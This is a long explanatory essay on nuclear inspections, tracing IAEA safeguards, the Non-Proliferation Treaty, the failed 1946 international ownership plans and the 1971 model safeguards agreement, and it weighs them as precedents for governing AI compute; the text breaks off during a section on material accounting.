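# Intrusive nuclear inspections and state sovereignty as a precedent for trading freedom for catastrophe prevention

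## What states give up when they accept nuclear inspections

A nuclear inspection is a check by outsiders on what a state does with its uranium and plutonium. The main inspecting body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. Its inspectors count and measure nuclear material, take samples, seal containers and leave cameras running in fuel stores. These measures, called safeguards, have the narrow purpose of finding out whether a government is turning material from its power stations and laboratories into bombs. Nearly every country now accepts some form of safeguards, although a state ordinarily has the right to keep foreign officials off its territory.

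States' acceptance of nuclear inspections is now used to argue for similar controls on other dangerous technologies. According to this argument, states let foreign inspectors into a sensitive industry because the alternative was a world with many nuclear powers and a greater risk of mass death, so comparable intrusion should be acceptable for any other technology that could kill on the same scale. Writers on advanced AI often use this argument. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes international control of the computing power that trains AI models, ranks the nuclear regime and the ban on chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for binding commitments backed by technical inspection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that inspection regimes can grow. The first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors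 and small power reactors, while today's are extensive, intrusive and, it says, widely respected. As evidence of that respect, it cites the fact that 178 of the 193 members of the United Nations belong to the IAEA. This is weak evidence, since a state can join for help with reactors or radiotherapy, and inspections rest on separate agreements.

Other work on AI is more doubtful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that the idea of an "IAEA for AI" is prominent in the literature, but that most analyses also stress its limits, such as the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and the fact that software is harder to track than metal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that relies on historical precedents throughout, cautions that a precedent shows governments can carry out a plan, not that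 the plan will work.

### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most nuclear inspections today follow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The text, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, has eleven short articles. Under the treaty, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

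Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a non-nuclear-weapon state promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It gets two things back. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament.

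The promises differ in how firmly they bind. A state that joined at the start had 180 days to begin negotiating its safeguards agreement and then eighteen months to bring it into force, after which inspectors would check its conduct. Article VI has no deadline beyond "an early date" and no inspectors. Fear of mass death was certainly part of the reasoning behind the treaty, since the preamble speaks of the devastation of nuclear war and the need to make every effort to avert it. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several models for governing AI, describes states as accepting safeguards in return for access to civilian technology. If that was the main motive, the case shows that governments will accept some loss of privacy in return for a benefit, rather than because the danger is great.

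### Why the same plants serve power and bombs

Inspectors' work is harder because the civilian and military industries use the same machines to enrich uranium. In natural uranium, about seven atoms in every thousand are uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb designer wants about 90 per cent. An enrichment plant, usually a hall full of centrifuges, raises the proportion by removing uranium-238. If a plant started with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and lost no uranium-235, it would have to remove 825 atoms to reach 4 per cent, leaving 175, seven of them uranium-235. It would then have to remove only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent. Real plants do lose some uranium-235, but an operator who has made reactor fuel has still done roughly two-thirds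 of the work of producing weapon-grade uranium.

The other route to a bomb is to make plutonium in a reactor. Uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can form the core of a bomb once a chemical plant has separated it from the spent fuel. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes two ways to abuse a reactor under inspection. The operator can remove declared fuel, or can put undeclared uranium in or around the reactor core to produce plutonium that appears in no record. Inspectors can detect the first by confirming that the declared fuel is still on the site. The second is harder to detect because all the declared fuel may still be there.

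Banning these machines would effectively ban much of nuclear power, so the NPT leaves them legal and requires monitoring of the nuclear material instead. It also allows some military uses. Carlson and colleagues point out that a non-nuclear-weapon state may lawfully use nuclear material to power a submarine, since a submarine reactor is not an explosive.

### Who inspects, who judges, who enforces

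The IAEA spreads nuclear technology and checks how states use it. Under its Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states. The outgoing Board chooses the 13 most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full IAEA membership elects the other 22 by region. Each Board member has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and reports the case to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

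The IAEA's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical help, ask for the return of material it supplied and suspend a member's privileges. Only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind all states, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a permanent seat and a veto there. Nobody below the Council can compel a government to admit inspectors, so an inspector who is refused entry can only report it.

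The IAEA nonetheless does a large volume of work. It opened its four-yearly safeguards symposium in Vienna on 9 November 2026 with a video of the previous year's activity. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states during 2025, along with nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and more than 24,000 seals verified.

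On average, inspectors are seldom at any one site. The IAEA reported a little over 3,000 field activities in 2024 at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or between two and three per site. Seals and cameras cover much of the time between visits. States' obligations also differ. Of the 190 states under safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements, which cover all their nuclear material. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, admitted inspectors only to particular plants and items. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offered selected facilities for inspection and could later withdraw material from it. Three non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT still had no comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* noted in June 2026 that two of them, Guinea and Somalia, had brought theirs into force that year.

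### What the host gives up

The first thing a state gives up is secrecy. Under safeguards, it hands over plant designs, keeps operating records that inspectors can demand to see, and accepts cameras that run when no inspector is present. Some of this information is dangerous, since a good description of a centrifuge hall would help another country build one. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026), a report that draws on the experience of former negotiators, lists among the central problems of any inspection agreement how to verify compliance without exposing such secrets and how much intrusion a given level of confidence is worth.

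The host state also loses some control over who comes in. The IAEA's Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but with considerable limits. The IAEA must consult the state before it assigns an inspector, and the state may send escorts as long as they cause no delay. Inspectors have access only as far as is relevant to the arrangement in question, so the individual agreement determines how far they can go. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement that dates from 1997, opens more places to inspectors than the basic agreements do.

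Companies also worry about inspections, because firms that enrich uranium or make fuel compete with one another, and an inspector learns how much a plant produces and something about how it works. The Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets, and Article III of the NPT requires safeguards to avoid hampering a country's economic development. These rules reduce the commercial loss but don't eliminate it, because the firm has still shown its process to employees of an organisation whose members include its rivals' governments.

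The largest concession is the strategic option of building a bomb quickly. A government with an enrichment plant and no inspectors could hope to make weapon material before its neighbours noticed. Under inspection, it can no longer expect to do this unseen. The government keeps its plant and engineers, and it can still lawfully leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Article X permits withdrawal on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised a country's supreme interests.

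How much that loss matters depends on whether the government wants a bomb. A state that doesn't want one gives up little and gains some assurance about its neighbours, while a state that does gives up nearly everything that made its civilian plant useful for building one. Many of the 191 states have little or no nuclear material, and the IAEA applies simplified procedures to them. Their consent is poor evidence that intrusion is tolerable, because they have so little to inspect. Consent is better evidence when it comes from states with a large nuclear industry, a dangerous neighbour or something to hide.

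### Sovereignty and liberty

Whether accepting inspections reduces a state's sovereignty depends on what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines its core meaning as supreme authority within a territory, and compares recognition by other states to a no-trespassing law. Here, sovereignty means a state's recognised authority over its own territory and affairs, including the right to refuse outsiders entry and the right to bind itself by treaty. A state can use its right to make treaties to give up part of its right to refuse entry, and the same act then limits its sovereignty in one respect and exercises it in another.

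Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguishes two parts of sovereignty. "Vattelian" sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority. "International legal" sovereignty is recognition by other states, which gives a state the standing to make agreements. Members of the European Union used their international legal sovereignty to compromise their Vattelian sovereignty when they set up a common court. Krasner also distinguishes contracts from coercion. In a contract, rulers accept a limit on condition that the other signatories keep their side, and nobody ends up worse off. In coercion, a stronger state uses credible threats to make a weaker one worse off.

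On paper the NPT is a contract, and even its withdrawal clause describes a departing state as "exercising its national sovereignty". But consent is not always free of pressure, because Article III forbids every party to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards. A government outside the treaty must therefore still accept inspectors if it wants these imports from a party, and its freedom to refuse depends on how badly it needs them.

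Personal liberty is different from sovereignty, though the two are easy to confuse because they share a vocabulary. Krasner quotes Christian Wolff, another eighteenth-century jurist, on the "natural liberty of nations", by which Wolff meant a nation's independence from the will of other nations. A person's liberty is freedom from interference in what that person does, says and reads, and the interference is most likely to come from the person's own government. Sovereignty and personal liberty can vary independently. A dictatorship that admits inspectors limits its sovereignty without changing how free its subjects are, and a government that refuses all inspectors can still open all its citizens' letters.

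Nuclear safeguards reach individuals only through the Statute's right of access to any person whose occupation involves the safeguarded material or equipment. An inspector may question a reactor operator about the reactor to account for uranium and plutonium, and the questions do not concern the operator's private life. A scheme that monitored individuals in case one of them was building a weapon would need further justification because those people, unlike states that accept inspections, would not have signed a treaty and could not withdraw on three months' notice.

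### Five questions

How far the nuclear case supports intrusion elsewhere depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who consented? A government that signs for the sake of reactors has consented in a fuller sense than one that signs after a defeat or under threat of sanctions, and neither signature is the consent of its citizens.

2. How deep did the access go? "Comparable" intrusion has to mean comparable with what inspectors could really see and enter, which was at first much less than the language of the Statute suggests.

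3. Did it work? Few states have nuclear weapons. Inspections may be one reason, but alliances, expense and plain lack of interest could have produced much of the same result, and the effects are hard to separate.

4. Did it last? A state can leave the treaty lawfully, or can remain inside and stop co-operating: as Rey Maté (2026), in *El OIEA denuncia que lleva más de un año sin verificar*, reported in November, the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's nuclear programme for more than a year.

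5. Did those under inspection think it fair? Five states kept their weapons while the others submitted to checks, and non-nuclear-weapon states have objected to this throughout. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls the result structural domination, on the ground that the affected states have little control over enforcement. The charge fits the Security Council, with its five vetoes, better than it fits the Board of Governors, where states without nuclear weapons hold most of the votes.

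## The failed plan for international ownership, 1945 to 1949

The earliest plan for controlling nuclear technology went far beyond inspection. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority take over the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. States gave up much less under the treaties they later signed.

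Scientists raised the danger of a nuclear arms race before governments did. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill about a postwar arms race in May 1944, and Franklin Roosevelt that August (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project early, because he thought secrecy would feed the suspicion that drives an arms race. Churchill and Roosevelt decided against it in September. Bohr argued for openness again in a public letter to the United Nations in 1950, but by then both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb.

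In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly, with Soviet agreement, created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, led them, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, supplied much of the science. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their conclusions and is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

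### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system. They concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons would give no security if it relied only on inspection and governments kept their own nuclear plants. The same plant can make material for power or bombs, so an inspector has to judge what the owner intends to do with the material, with little evidence except the owner's word.

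Inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they were watching. An agency that only inspected would do no research of its own, so it would fall behind, and it could hardly search for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to it. The consultants also did not expect able people to want the job, because policing and auditing offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

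By one estimate, 300 inspectors would have to watch a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. They would check instruments, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably students were working. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 identified rivalry between nations as the main reason inspection alone would fail. Each inspection would be a public challenge to the host government's good faith, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme. Better instruments could not solve this problem as long as countries competed for uranium and reactors.

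### Ownership in place of inspection

The consultants proposed changing what counted as an offence. An Atomic Development Authority, attached to the United Nations, would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. A government that opened its own uranium mine would then be breaking the law, and nobody would have to prove what it meant to do with the ore. Other states would have warning years before a bomb existed.

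The scheme relied on physics and geology. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium can yield bomb material only with uranium to start the process. The consultants also believed that rich deposits occurred only in special geological conditions, which would limit the area surveyors had to search.

States and companies would keep the work that the consultants judged safe, such as medical isotopes, small research reactors and, in time, power stations, under licence from the Authority. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, mixed with material that made it unsuitable for a bomb and was very hard to remove. The Authority's own reactors would have to make this fuel and would generate power in the process, so about half of all nuclear electricity would come from an international monopoly. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among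 countries to keep a strategic balance. If it suspected a secret plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the state to allow entry.

This plan would have restricted states more than inspection alone, but individuals less. Governments and domestic companies would have lost the right to mine their countries' uranium, but foreign officials would not have needed to keep track of physics students.

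Parts of the design were weak. By June 1946 American officials were already playing down denaturing. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by the Los Alamos laboratory, notes that by the 1950s uranium had proved much more abundant than believed, so controlling every mine was no longer workable. Even if all the governments had signed in 1946, they would probably have had to redesign the system within ten years.

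### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman who had advised Roosevelt and Woodrow Wilson, to present the American position to the UN Commission, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch's main addition to the consultants' plan was punishment for violations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the international authority and most of its powers, but called for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, where the consultants had wanted ownership of almost all of them.

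The consultants had counted on other nations seeing a violation early enough to act, alone or together. Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance and make them as immediate and certain as possible. They would apply to anyone who held a bomb illegally, separated bomb material, seized one of the Authority's plants, interfered with its work or ran a dangerous project without its licence. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council could use a veto to protect a violator. He also raised the possibility of punishing individuals as well as states, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials.

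Baruch argued for dropping the veto because the Security Council might have little time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an international plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Still, dropping the veto may not have added much to the plan. Punishing the United States or the Soviet Union would have meant a war between great powers, and a majority vote would not have made that war any easier to fight.

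Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its production knowledge only after the control system, including its punishments, was working effectively. Acheson's committee had already left the date open. It had also suggested that the Authority take charge of raw materials first, then industrial plants, then explosives. In that order, the Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists and reveal its uranium while the United States still had bombs and was possibly building more.

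The Americans would also have given something up. The consultants acknowledged in the transition section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that any such plan would probably hasten the end of the American monopoly, because the Authority would need American knowledge. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information needed to discuss the plan could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

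### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which covered weapons that used atomic energy. States would have to destroy all their atomic weapons, finished and unfinished, within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). Only one state had atomic weapons at the time. *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report from that July on Papers Past, says Gromyko insisted that nations themselves should punish violators within their own borders.

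Gromyko gave a fuller defence in a speech on 14 February 1947, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He argued that atomic bombs were weapons of aggression whose main use was to kill civilians in large cities, and that governments could ban them as they had banned the use of poison gas in war. A full control system, he said, would take time to work out even if the talks went smoothly. If the ban had to wait for it, American factories would go on making bombs, and Washington could use them to apply political pressure. He also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly of atomic energy production, which he called an illusion because no country could hold one indefinitely.

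The two governments were closer on punishment than the quarrel over the veto suggests. Gromyko agreed that violators should not escape, but wanted the Security Council to deal with them under the existing Charter, with the veto intact. He said that abandoning the veto meant assuming from the beginning that the great powers would be the ones to cheat. He accepted some inspection, and agreed that a control body could decide some inspection matters by majority, but he opposed foreign management. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reports that he said in a speech of 5 March 1947 that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs.

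Soviet fears of a lasting American lead had some basis in the American documents. One of the consultants' tests for a good plan was that its collapse would leave a nation such as the United States "in a relatively secure position, compared to any other nation". American engineers would still know how to build a bomb after the last one was gone, while a Soviet Union that had kept its promises would have had no such experience and no bomb plants of its own.

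The case against a ban without controls was just as strong. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, answered Gromyko by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, and pointed out that the major powers had kept researching gas and germ warfare after the 1925 protocol. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs and then had to trust that a closed country was not making any. The Soviet Union was secretly developing a bomb, using information its spies had obtained from Los Alamos.

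### The vote of December 1946

On 30 December 1946 the UN Commission adopted a report that largely followed the American proposals. Ten members voted for it and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb, the Soviet Union abstained on the ground that the plan did not prohibit the weapon. The report did call for a prohibition as part of a treaty on control and inspection, but Gromyko wanted a separate convention at once.

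Despite the majority's victory, the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Poland had asked for proposals that all the permanent members of the Security Council could accept. In February Warren Austin, the American delegate, welcomed the common ground on punishment, but this did not lead to an agreement. Gromyko was still demanding his convention in a June 1948 speech recorded by the United Nations. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

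### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two powers expected different things from an agreement, their interests conflicted around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had itself given up whatever hope it had. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians have studied the Soviet side much less than the American.

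Evidence from the Soviet side suggests that better terms might not have helped. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction to Soviet documents on the talks, describes Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov as following the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. Summerscales puts more weight on Baruch's role, since the Soviet government showed cautious interest in the Acheson-Lilienthal report and then immediately rejected Baruch's version. But cautious interest fell far short of agreeing to let foreigners run Soviet mines, which the Acheson-Lilienthal report also required. Baruch's veto clause probably did more to help the Soviet government justify its refusal than to cause it.

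Secrecy was partly to blame for the plan's failure. Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, had argued that nobody could hide facts of nature for long and that trying to do so would push the Soviet Union into a secret programme. In 1948, Oppenheimer considered Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of the explanation, but he also blamed American politicians for preaching openness while guarding their secrets, and for relying on UN meetings when they should have approached the Soviet leaders directly. Nobody tried the early candour that Bohr had urged, so it is impossible to say whether it would have worked. By 1946, Moscow would have learned less from it than Bohr had hoped, because of what Soviet spies had already found out.

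Because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, they deadlocked over the order of concessions. Either plan required one side to expose itself first and rely on the other to follow. A schedule that matched each Soviet disclosure with a cut in American bombs might have reduced the disagreement, but neither government changed its position in the six months after Baruch's speech.

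Soviet concerns about sovereignty are hard to separate from distrust of the West. Gromyko accepted majority decisions on inspection, which he would have had no reason to do if the Soviets had objected to outside authority as such. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, says that the Soviets were wary of Western inspectors on their territory and believed that the United States had an unfair advantage in the Security Council. They would have been giving authority to a body in which they expected to be outvoted. The American government offered to give up the same rights over its own industry, but it had reason to expect friendlier treatment.

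The 1946 negotiations are a precedent for states refusing to give up sovereignty to prevent catastrophe. The first plan for nuclear control was also the most intrusive, and the United States offered it to its main rival. Both governments knew the danger, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been bombed less than a year earlier, but they still could not agree. One failure between two hostile powers cannot show that no group of states would ever accept international ownership, and *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* takes up the idea again for AI. But when the IAEA opened in 1957, states kept their mines and plants and outsiders inspected them, which was the arrangement Lilienthal's consultants had called hopeless.

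## Limited inspection in exchange for nuclear technology, 1953 to 1972

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in a speech that became known as "Atoms for Peace". Governments with uranium and other nuclear materials would give some to an international agency, which would distribute them for electricity, medicine and agriculture. No country would have to give up any mines, plants or bombs. Countries that received material would promise to use it peacefully, and the agency would check that they did.

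The United States had less to protect than in 1946, because the Soviet Union and Britain now had bombs and other countries were learning to build reactors by themselves. Washington could at least attach conditions if it offered help. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected in 1954 that spreading reactors would spread the means of making bombs. The American and Soviet governments eventually accepted inspection as the remedy.

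### India's objection to the IAEA Statute

Delegates from 81 countries met in New York in the autumn of 1956 to agree on the Statute of the new IAEA. Under the draft, only countries that took material, equipment or information from the agency would have to admit its inspectors. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme and led the Indian delegation, objected that poorer countries would be inspected while the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could go on making bombs without inspection.

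Bhabha also objected to how far the controls would spread over time. A reactor that runs on donated uranium makes plutonium, which can fuel another reactor, which makes more plutonium. If inspectors followed the material through every generation, a single gift of fuel could eventually put much of a country's nuclear industry under inspection. India particularly disliked the IAEA's proposed power over surplus plutonium. Under the compromise, a country could keep the plutonium it needed for research and for reactors it had or was building, and the IAEA could only require it to deposit the excess. The conference then adopted the Statute unanimously.

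The Statute formally treated all countries alike, since any country that took the IAEA's help would face the same inspections. But Bhabha argued that only some countries needed the help. The inequality later became law under the NPT, which India refused to join.

### Inspecting one reactor at a time

The IAEA never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. At first, some suppliers sent their own inspectors to check on what they had sold. They then began to hand these inspections over to the IAEA, and this became the main way the agency gained access to countries' nuclear plants.

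According to Carlson and colleagues, the IAEA first applied safeguards in 1959, to JRR-3, a Japanese research reactor whose uranium Canada had supplied through the agency. The Board of Governors approved a general safeguards system in January 1961, but only for reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts. In 1962 inspectors began work in Japan, Finland and the Congo, and at four reactors that the United States had volunteered. The Board extended the system to larger reactors in 1965, to plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968.

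A reactor is fairly easy to inspect. The fuel comes in solid, numbered assemblies, so an inspector can count them. The amount of plutonium a reactor makes depends largely on how much energy it generates, so a record of its energy output helps show whether the operator has been running it for some other purpose.

These agreements applied only to particular items and to the material made with them. A country could admit inspectors to an imported reactor and lawfully run a home-built one without inspection. The promises of peaceful use were also open to dispute. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and called the explosion peaceful. The IAEA then rewrote the standard promise in its agreements to rule out nuclear explosives of any kind.

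### Article III and the industrial countries

Ireland asked the United Nations in 1958 to act against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union presented separate draft treaties in 1965 and identical ones in August 1967, which left Article III, on inspection, blank.

The completed Article III required safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material, a large step up from inspecting imported items. By the end of 1968, only Mexico had accepted such safeguards, under a separate Latin American treaty. The article's stated aim is to prevent the diversion of "nuclear energy" to weapons, but it applies safeguards only to nuclear material. They therefore don't cover a team that designs detonators without handling uranium or plutonium. Carlson and colleagues suggest that the drafters chose material because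 inspectors could verify it and because nobody can build a bomb without it.

The strongest resistance to inspections in 1967 came from countries with advanced industries and no nuclear weapons. The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, describes the objections of Japan and the European Community's non-nuclear members, which included West Germany and Italy. They expected inspections to interrupt production and expose trade secrets, because inspectors would have access to plants and records. American and British companies would face neither problem, although they sold reactors and fuel in the same markets.

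A West German factory might even have to admit an inspector from the Soviet bloc. The governments that raised this objection were asking why a treaty against nuclear weapons should give an industrial advantage to countries that already had them, not claiming a right to build their own.

A further difficulty was that Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands already had inspectors. In 1957 they had signed a treaty to create Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which kept accounts of their civilian nuclear material and sent its own staff to check them. The members did not want a second set of inspectors to repeat this work, but the Soviet government would not accept Euratom's findings alone, since that would have meant trusting a group of Western countries to inspect each other.

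The solution lay in Article III, which allows countries to make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Euratom could therefore sign jointly with its members and keep its inspectors, while the IAEA checked Euratom's findings and made its own measurements. The parties signed this agreement in 1973, and it took effect in 1977. Much of the inspecting in West Germany and Italy thus remained with an organisation to which they belonged.

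### The American and British offers

On 2 December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls the offers "instrumental" in persuading the main industrial countries, and reports that West Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance. The bureau is part of the US government, so it has some reason to rate the offers highly. West Germany and Japan also depended on American military protection and enriched uranium, and they probably had several reasons for agreeing.

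The offers addressed the complaint about competition, because American and British companies would now bear some of the same inconvenience. The treaty was still unequal, since each government chose which plants to list and could withdraw them later.

Even this limited equality was expensive. Inspecting every plant the United States and Britain offered would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because there were as many of them as there were plants in all the non-nuclear-weapon states. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had advanced designs or raised concerns about international competition. West Germany, Italy and Japan endorsed the idea.

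When the American agreement took effect in December 1980, the United States listed more than 200 plants, and the IAEA initially chose two power reactors and a fuel factory for full inspection. The choice of plants mattered more to the competitors than the number. By the end of 1984, the IAEA had selected every American commercial factory that made fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for lighter reporting duties. It also inspected an American centrifuge enrichment plant between 1983 and 1985, with some unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls.

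The doubters were slow to ratify the NPT. West Germany signed it in November 1969 and Japan in February 1970, but West Germany and Italy ratified it only in May 1975 and Japan in June 1976. By then they knew exactly what inspectors would be allowed to do, because governments had spent most of a year negotiating it.

### What the model agreement allowed

In April 1970 the IAEA's Board set up a committee to draft a standard agreement for the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states. Nearly 50 governments took part, and the committee held 82 meetings before it finished in March 1971. The IAEA published the result as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It is a model, and binds a state only through the comprehensive safeguards agreement based on it.

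The opening clauses repeat Article III's requirement for safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material, and give the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that the state meets it. During the talks, one government proposed limiting inspectors to material that the state had reported, but the committee rejected this.

However, safeguards on "all" material do not cover mining or ore processing, and full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel. In 1971, governments thus exempted the mines that Lilienthal's consultants had wanted to put under international ownership.

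A state first sends the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, along with design information about its plants. Inspectors can then make "ad hoc" visits to check the list, and may go anywhere that the list, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. Access is much narrower in the routine inspections that follow. Inspectors may see the plant's records but may enter only its "strategic points", which the state and the IAEA agree on in advance. These are places where inspectors can measure the material as it passes, or where a seal or camera would be useful. West German engineers at the Karlsruhe research centre had promoted this approach because inspectors learn less about a process from a few fixed measuring points than from walking through the whole plant.

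At the strategic points, inspectors can compare the records with the reports sent to Vienna, measure material independently, check that the plant's instruments are accurate and obtain duplicates of the operator's samples. They may not run any equipment or give orders to the staff.

The IAEA model also caps inspection time, measured in man-days of up to eight hours of access for one inspector. Each reactor can receive up to 50 man-days of inspection a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the yearly cap in man-days is 30 times the square root of the number of kilograms it holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater. A plant that processes 8,000 kg could receive about 2,700 man-days a year, enough for seven inspectors every day. At the largest plants the cap was generous, and the restrictions on where inspectors could go mattered more.

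Operators usually know when inspectors are coming. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice for most others. It can make some routine inspections, chosen at random, without notice, but it is supposed to tell the state roughly when to expect them.

A state can also refuse an inspector, or withdraw its acceptance later, without giving a reason. The IAEA proposes each inspector by name and nationality, and the state has 30 days to answer. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board. The right to refuse inspectors addressed the fear of spies, but it also gave an uncooperative government a lawful way to remove inspectors who knew its plants well.

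Several clauses protect commercial secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and must keep it confidential, as its Statute already required. Inspectors can study especially sensitive drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. A state can also ask for a secret step in a process to be treated as a closed box, so that inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out but never see the machinery inside. This works only if inspectors need to know quantities, because they would have to look at the machinery to find out what it was for.

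The model agreement provides for special inspections when routine access is not enough. The IAEA can request one if it considers the state's information, including its explanations, inadequate for the agency to do its job. A special inspection can cover places that routine inspectors cannot enter, but the IAEA must first consult the state, and the state must consent to the extra access. If they disagree, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to provide it without delay. A state that still refuses is in breach of its agreement.

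The Board can report a state to the Security Council without proving that missing plutonium went into a bomb. It only has to find that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, which the model agreement defines to include use for "purposes unknown". A government therefore can't defend itself simply by refusing to explain where its material went.

### Counting material that sticks to pipes

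The model agreement makes material accounting the main method of safeguards. The principle is the same as in a shop's stocktaking. Inspectors divide a plant into areas and have the operator measure everything that enters or leaves each one. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator stops work and measures what is there. The difference between the amount that should be there and the amount found is the material unaccounted for:

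material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

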